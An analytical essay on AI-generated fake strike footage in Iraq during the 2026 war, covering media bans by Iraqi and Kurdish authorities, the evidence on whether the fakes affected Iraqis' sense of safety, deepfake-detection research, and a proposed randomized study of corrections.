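
Before the war, the Communications and Media Commission (CMC) had treated criticism of the security forces as misinformation. In December 2024 it told channels not to host analysts whose false statements made the public sceptical of the security services, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Militia-Led Communications Commission Clamps Down on Press Coverage of Security Issues*. It also asked channels to set aside daily airtime for the forces' achievements.

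The CMC also had a way to get posts removed from Facebook. A free-expression group complained in October 2025 that the CMC was secretly pressing companies to block content, and Meta confirmed that it had restricted two posts at the Iraqi government's request. According to Shafaq News' *Iraq threatens press freedom with secretive content bans, AEFI* (2025), the CMC had threatened advertising bans and blocked payments. The content at issue involved allegations of corruption and judicial bias. No evidence has surfaced that the CMC used the same pressure against fake strike videos.

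In Erbil, the dispute is over who may regulate the press. Saman Fawzi, a media law expert quoted in Omer's *Press in Crossfire*, said that parliament should set the limits, but the Region's parliament had been inactive for years. Fawzi accepted that security agencies could complain to prosecutors about a journalist who disclosed military secrets, but not that they could punish an outlet themselves.

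The Region's Press Law No. 35 of 2007 prohibits banning or seizing newspapers. The Metro Center's director told Omer that no law allows the closure of any media outlet. The newspaper clause doesn't obviously protect a television channel like Al Jazeera. But the head of the Kurdistan Journalists Syndicate, who defended the security agencies' right to issue instructions, gave no legal basis for it either, and said that any instructions had to respect the press law.

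The word "unprofessional" makes the rules worse because reporters can't tell in advance what it covers. Nabaz Rashad, a correspondent in Erbil, told Omer that the Asayish had called with a warning to stop working.

### Whether the bans left room for fakes

On 25 March, two weeks after the KRG's order to the public, the outlet 964 argued that banning coverage had "merely changed its source". In a statement quoted by Omer, it said people were turning to unverified Telegram channels, unregulated social media and foreign outlets, which made it easier for misinformation to spread. 964 had an obvious interest in relaxing the rules, and it gave no figures.

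Reporters support the first half of the argument, that reliable information had become scarcer. Zhilia Ali, a correspondent in Sulaymaniyah, told Omer that reports now named the city where a drone or missile had landed but not the exact place. Several other outlets described a noticeable drop in coverage. Rashad said people in Erbil could hear gunfire and drones that the media didn't report.

The second half of the claim, that fakes increased as a result, has much weaker support. The enlarged fire at Erbil airport was circulating by 1 March, four days before the first known restriction there. The Basra rumour spread on 5 March, almost two weeks before Baghdad banned strike footage. The bans can't have caused either. Shafaq's article appeared after the bans, but also after three weeks of attacks, which would have increased demand for footage anyway.

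A better test would compare the number of fakes per real attack under the two governments from 7 to 18 March, when the KRG's restrictions on strike footage covered social media users but the Interior Ministry in Baghdad had not yet announced its ban. A researcher could use archived posts to check whether the Kurdistan Region had more fakes per attack. Nobody has published such a count, and it would need careful interpretation because people in Kurdistan use different platforms and faced different attacks.

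The argument is much stronger when applied to disproving fakes. If the fire at Erbil airport had happened two weeks later, anyone in the Region who posted the original photograph AFP relied on would have broken the KRG's order.

The same problem affects geolocation. In its March warnings, the CMC said that publishing the coordinates of sensitive sites broke its rules, according to 964media. Misbar's check of the Victory Base video, published on the day of those warnings, included such coordinates, so an Iraqi broadcaster that aired it could have faced a penalty.

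The authorities could have made up for some of this by publishing pictures themselves after a delay, or by denying false stories quickly and under their own names. The false story about captured pilots in Basra gave them an early chance to issue a denial, but none from a named Iraqi body has been found.

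## What the fakes did to Iraqis' sense of safety

Shafaq News wrote on 23 March that fake footage was changing how Iraqis saw "their own security landscape". The article's direct evidence is quotations from two residents, neither of whom mentions feeling unsafe. Sana Abdulrahman, 24, said, "I no longer trust social media," and complained that even the news media sometimes seemed to serve different agendas. Hassan Ali, who had repeatedly believed videos that he later discovered were fake, said people saw hundreds of clips a day and tended "to believe them without questioning".

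A clip can change someone's sense of safety only if they see it, believe it and conclude that the danger to them has changed. Ali's account covers seeing and believing. Abdulrahman's is about trust in social media, which a person can lose without feeling more or less safe. Someone in Baghdad could believe fake footage of a fire in al-Anbar and still feel as safe on their own street as before.

### What the experts predicted

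The four experts in the article made stronger claims than the residents. Karim Al-Jabri, a psychologist, said repeated exposure to fakes could cause confusion, anxiety and a lasting sense of uncertainty, and that many users made this worse by reposting clips without checking them. Othman Akram, a technology analyst, warned of a "trust collapse" in which people who discover some fakes begin to doubt verified information too. Mohamad Awada, who works on educational technology, expected constant exposure to gradually weaken people's ability to tell real material from fake, especially among the young.

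These predictions are reasonable, but the article cites no survey, experiment or clinical case to support them. Al-Jabri's prediction is also hard to test, because he said exposure could lead to either desensitisation or heightened fear. Almost any change in Iraqis' mood would fit it unless he also specified who would react which way.

Awada's prediction is easier to test, and it could be wrong. Someone like Ali, who has been fooled several times, might get better at spotting fakes with practice. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same people similar tests several months apart.

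### Three ways to misjudge danger

Fakes could lead people to overestimate danger, underestimate it, or stop trusting their own judgement. People would behave differently in each case.

People who overestimate the danger might keep their children home from school, stop going to work or leave a district that nobody is attacking. They lose money and sleep, but they are at least being careful.

People who have seen so many fake explosions that a real one no longer seems urgent could underestimate the risk. They might ignore a warning, go up to the roof to film a drone or walk over to look at the wreckage. This is probably the most dangerous of the three effects.

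People who no longer know what to believe might check their phones every few minutes, call relatives near the reported strike, or wait for confirmation that never comes. Others might stop following the news and do whatever their neighbours do.

The table uses invented figures to show how a researcher could tell these effects apart. Its hypothetical residents receive messages about an approaching drone, some true and some false.

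| Effect of the fakes | Take shelter after a true message | Take shelter after a false message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Overestimating danger | 95% | 50% |
| Underestimating danger | 50% | 5% |
| No longer knowing | 55% | 45% |

Overestimating raises both percentages, and underestimating lowers both. When people no longer know what to believe, their reactions depend less on whether the message is true, so the two percentages move closer together.

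Asking people only how afraid they feel would miss much of the fakes' effect. If fakes frightened a fifth of Baghdad's residents and made another fifth complacent, the average level of fear could stay the same.

The best-documented wartime example of people doubting real warnings comes from Iran. During the attacks of June 2025, Alimardani and Rigot write, Iranians by default distrusted Israeli warnings of strikes on civilian areas, which put them at greater risk. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside the real ones. But the real warnings were often vague or inaccurate, and some arrived while people were asleep, so even there it's impossible to say how much of the doubt came from AI.

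### Fear with real causes

Iraqis had good reason to be afraid in March whether or not they had seen a fake. On 21 March, two days before Shafaq's article appeared, a drone fell on a family's house in Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Airwars (2026) identifies the injured as Ali Hamid Sharyan al-Samili and two sons, at least one of them a child, though Al Jazeera reported only two people hurt. A local Facebook page noted that the house was near Victory Base.

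A security source told Shafaq News that two drones carrying explosives had come down in Abu Ghraib. Initial assessments suggested that they had malfunctioned before reaching their targets. A drone aimed at an American site could therefore endanger people who lived some distance from one, so their fear is not evidence that they had seen too many fakes.

On the night of 7 April, something hit a residential building in al-Amiriya, in western Baghdad, and killed Muhammad Qaddouri and his eight-year-old son, Siraj. A resident told a journalist that the victims had been standing in front of the entrance and that almost nobody indoors was hurt. The 36 sources collected by Airwars (2026) disagree about the weapon and who fired it. Some describe a drone, others a rocket or missile, and the Interior Ministry called it a projectile. One account, citing the ministry, blamed local armed factions whose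 rockets had missed the military base at Baghdad's airport, but another blamed the United States and Israel.

The deaths show that the stray weapons people feared in March were a real danger. They also show that Iraqis could be unsure what had hit a neighbour's house even when no AI was involved, because witnesses and news outlets had only partial information. But the deaths came two weeks after Shafaq's article, so they can't explain what residents told its reporter.

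Journalists and residents posted real video from the street in al-Amiriya, including footage of the bereaved family. People who said that week that social media had made them afraid might have been thinking of that footage. Researchers who ask only about "videos of attacks" would count their fear as an effect of fakes.

Low-flying warplanes alarmed people in Baghdad on 25 March, according to Shafaq News' *Warplanes over Baghdad spark panic after deadly strikes* (2026). Similar flights at dawn had come before air strikes on several military positions, and a security source said the aircraft had been identifying targets. Residents who heard jets again later that day could reasonably expect more strikes. The headline's "panic" seems too strong, though, because the correspondent described anxiety and unease and gave no count of people who fled or took shelter.

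Some of the anxiety that Al-Jabri described could have come from wartime hardships unrelated to explosions. Chatham House's *Iraqi civilians are paying the price of the Iran war* (2026) reports that basic food prices rose by 15 to 25 per cent and that households worried about salaries, medicine and electricity. Most had little savings and little confidence that the state would protect them. On 4 March, the day before the rumour about American pilots in Basra spread, a drop in gas supplies to a power plant in that province led to a nationwide blackout.

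A simple comparison of heavy and light social media users would therefore be misleading. If heavy users were more afraid, fakes might have frightened them, but frightened people also check their phones more often. People near a base might be more afraid and also use social media more, because they hear more explosions and want to know what they were.

Fakes don't necessarily frighten everyone who believes them. Chatham House describes Iraqis who were angry with Iran and its allies, and others who protested in solidarity with Iran and tried to storm the US embassy. Fabricated footage of a fire at an American base could lead a family living beside the base to keep their children indoors, while a militia supporter could see the fire as a victory.

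Excessive fear is also hard to identify. Most of the people the war killed in Iraq were fighters, so the average civilian's risk was low, but the al-Samili family faced a higher risk than someone in a village far from any target. To show that a fake made someone overestimate the danger, a researcher would need to know roughly how dangerous that person's neighbourhood was.

### What researchers have found about fake images

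The available experiments tested whether people can recognise AI images and how they treat real ones. None measured Iraqis' fear of attack, but some make Akram's and Awada's predictions more plausible.

In a test reported in *SynCred-Bench* (2026), 20 university students judged a mix of 100 AI-generated images and 100 others, with five students assessing each image. They correctly identified AI images 60.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 35.8% of the other images as AI-generated.

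Suppose an Iraqi with the same error rates saw 1,000 war images, of which 100 were fake. They would dismiss about 60 of the fakes and believe the other 40. They would also dismiss 322 genuine images, so about 84% of the images they dismissed would be real. They could therefore fear a strike that never happened and also ignore evidence of a real one.

Taking the majority view of the five students helped a little. The share of AI images they caught rose to 63.0%, and the share of other images they wrongly dismissed fell to 27.0%. An Iraqi family discussing a clip on WhatsApp might also benefit, but probably less, because the students judged separately while relatives influence one another.

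Twenty students are too few to represent any country. They also could not recognise a street in Erbil or ask a cousin there, as an Iraqi might. They judged still images, so the test left out convincing videos, which Ihab Adnan Sinjari, the technology expert in Shafaq's article, thought had the greatest influence.

A forced choice between "real" and "fake" also hides people who have no idea, because they have to guess and about half their guesses will be right. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a better format, used to study fake photographs in legal evidence. Its 136 participants each viewed ten authentic and ten synthetic images and could answer "Real", "Synthetic" or "Unsure". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and gave reasons for each answer. With "Unsure" as an option, researchers can measure whether people no longer know what to believe. The researchers excluded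 another 69 people who started the session but didn't finish, which would be a problem if the most confused people were also the most likely to give up.

Research from Sudan is closer to Iraqi conditions because it covers real reactions during a war. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined comments on X under two posts about voice recordings. One was an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief supposedly discussing an attack on civilians. Of the 106 comments analysed, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust.

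But few of the doubters mentioned AI. It accounted for 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed found in the distrustful comments, while distrust of the person who posted the recording accounted for 37%. Another 16.4% came from people who seemed to accept the recording and objected only to how the caption interpreted it. Many people therefore rejected a fake for reasons that would also have led them to reject a genuine recording from the same person.

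The other post came from Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who claimed that an embarrassing but authentic recording was AI-generated. Of 105 comments, 91.4% distrusted his claim and 1.9% accepted it. The liar's dividend evidently isn't automatic, and a politician with a bad reputation may get very little from it.

If Iraqis behave similarly, their reaction to a clip of a burning base would depend heavily on who posted it and which side they support. More fakes wouldn't necessarily make everyone more fearful or more doubtful. Someone who distrusts a militia channel, for example, could be less likely to fall for its fakes but also dismiss its genuine videos.

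The Sudanese evidence has important limits. Mohamed analysed the most-liked comments, which probably favours people with strong opinions, and warns against inferring beliefs from comments. Only 2.9% of comments under Ardol's post expressed uncertainty, and the share under the other post was smaller. These figures may be a poor measure of how many readers were unsure, because people who don't know what to think often don't comment. The recordings were also of political conversations, so listeners couldn't use them to decide whether to take shelter.

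Akram's "trust collapse" raises the question of whether people who learn about fakes also come to distrust genuine images, which researchers have tested more directly. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports an experiment in which short tips about specific visual flaws helped people spot deepfake images without reducing their trust in authentic ones. In some earlier studies, such tips had made people more sceptical of real content.

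The difference may come from what the participants saw. In one of the earlier studies they judged news headlines with pictures, so their existing beliefs about the headline could affect their answers, while in the 2025 experiment they judged pictures alone. Iraqis usually saw war footage with a caption naming an attacker and a place, which is closer to the conditions in which researchers found the loss of trust. A warning that only tells people to be suspicious might also do more harm than one that explains what to look for.

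### The missing surveys

Iraqis felt unusually safe before the war. In 2025, 81% of adults said they felt safe walking alone at night where they lived, up from 34% in 2009, according to Gallup's *Iraq Faces New Test 23 Years After Invasion*. Only 5% named safety and security as the country's most important problem. The question about walking at night probably measures fear of crime and street violence better than fear of drones, but it shows how much safer Iraqis had come to feel since the civil war.

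The Austrian Federal Office for Immigration and Asylum's *Iraq Socio-Economic Survey 2026* (2026) contains the last known prewar measurement of Iraqis' sense of safety. Between 6 and 27 January, the polling organisation IIACSS interviewed 600 people aged 16 to 35 by phone, 200 in each of three cities.

| City | Feel very safe in their neighbourhood | Feel rather safe |
|---|---|---|
| Baghdad | 61% | 33% |
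| Basra | 77% | 19% |
| Mosul | 87% | 11% |

The survey covered 200 people per city, so the Baghdad figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. It left out older people and Erbil, the city that appears in the best-documented Iraqi fake. More than 90% already felt very or rather safe, so almost any war would have pushed the figures down. A second survey in March would have measured the combined effect of everything that happened after January, including real strikes and power cuts.

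No survey taken after 28 February of Iraqis' sense of security or trust in the media has come to light. The regional polling project Arab Barometer interviewed Iraqis from 28 September to 2 November 2025, according to its *Gaza War and Regional Escalation Reshape Public Opinion Across MENA*, and those interviews are another possible baseline. But its *Changing Views of Iran After the 2026 War* says that, in the current round of surveys, only Mauritania, more than 3,000 miles from Iran, has data from after the war began.

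Robbins's *Arab Public Opinion amidst the Iran War* describes phone interviews with 8,475 people in seven Arab societies between May and July, but Iraq wasn't one of them. Robbins also suggests that the conflict may have increased trust in governments and security forces, as people rallied around their own side. If something similar happened in Iraq, trust in the army or state media could have risen even if fakes were reducing it, so a survey showing higher trust wouldn't prove that the fakes were harmless.

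Pollsters were able to survey people even in Iran about ten weeks after the April ceasefire. GAMAAN's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (2026) draws on a weighted sample of 31,450 people inside the country, whom pollsters reached in June through VPN tools used to get around internet censorship. Users of these tools may differ from other Iranians in ways that weighting can't fully correct. But the same approach, or ordinary phone interviews, could have produced at least some evidence from Iraq.

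### A study that could isolate the effect

Researchers could test how fakes affect Iraqis' sense of safety by sending corrections to a randomly chosen group and comparing it with a similar group that received none. They can't control where drones fall, but the corrections would let them vary how many people go on believing fakes. They wouldn't have to show frightening fakes to anyone during a war, since plenty are already circulating.

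The study could recruit adults through random phone numbers, as IIACSS did in January, and add Erbil to the three cities. After a first interview, a computer would assign each household at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- One group receives a short daily WhatsApp message on something unrelated to the war, such as football.
- Another receives a daily message explaining which war clips are false and where they came from.
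- The last receives the same corrections and a list of confirmed attacks, as far as local law allows.

Random assignment would put people from the same districts in all three groups, so the groups would experience roughly the same real strikes, blackouts and price rises. Any difference between the groups would then most likely come from the messages. Comparing the second and third groups would also show whether people need reliable news of real attacks as well as corrections, which matters in Iraq because officials published no full list of attacks.

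Suppose the share of people expecting a strike near their home within a week rose from 20% to 60% in the football group and from 20% to 54% in the corrections group. The corrections would then have reduced the rise by an estimated six percentage points, from 40 to 34. If only half the corrections group read the messages, and the messages had no effect on the rest, the effect among readers would be about 12 points. Most of the 40-point rise would still have other causes, or come from fakes that the messages failed to correct.

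The follow-up interview should cover more than fear. Interviewers could ask how many attacks had happened within five kilometres in the past week, accept "don't know" as an answer, and compare the estimates with the best available incident records. They could also ask what people did after the last warning they received, and whether it turned out to be true. The answers would show whether people overestimated or underestimated the number of nearby attacks, and whether they could still tell true warnings from false ones.

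A picture test with an "Unsure" option would show whether the corrections had damaged trust in genuine footage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI-generated content in social media feeds, includes another useful survey question, about how easy it would be to convince others that a real photo or video was AI-generated. Someone might be confident in their own judgement and still expect everyone else to dismiss real evidence.

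The study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 4,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference around the 50% mark at the usual 5% significance level. At the 22% response rate IIACSS planned for in January, that would mean calling more than 21,000 numbers, and more still to allow for people who drop out before the second interview. A sample of 600 split into two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

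Someone who received corrections might also forward them to a cousin in the football group, which would make the groups more alike and the effect look smaller. Assigning whole neighbourhoods to the same group would reduce this, but it would require a larger sample because neighbours often share the same experiences. In the Kurdistan Region, the researchers' list of attacks would also have to follow the rules on publishing locations and damage.

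The corrections could only cover fakes that someone had already checked, and very few Iraqi clips had been checked in March 2026, so researchers would need Iraqi fact-checkers working throughout the two weeks. It is too late to study the March fakes this way, because people can't reliably remember which clips they saw or how frightened they felt on a particular night. But drones were still hitting Iraq in November, so researchers could still test how new fakes affect people who live with real attacks.
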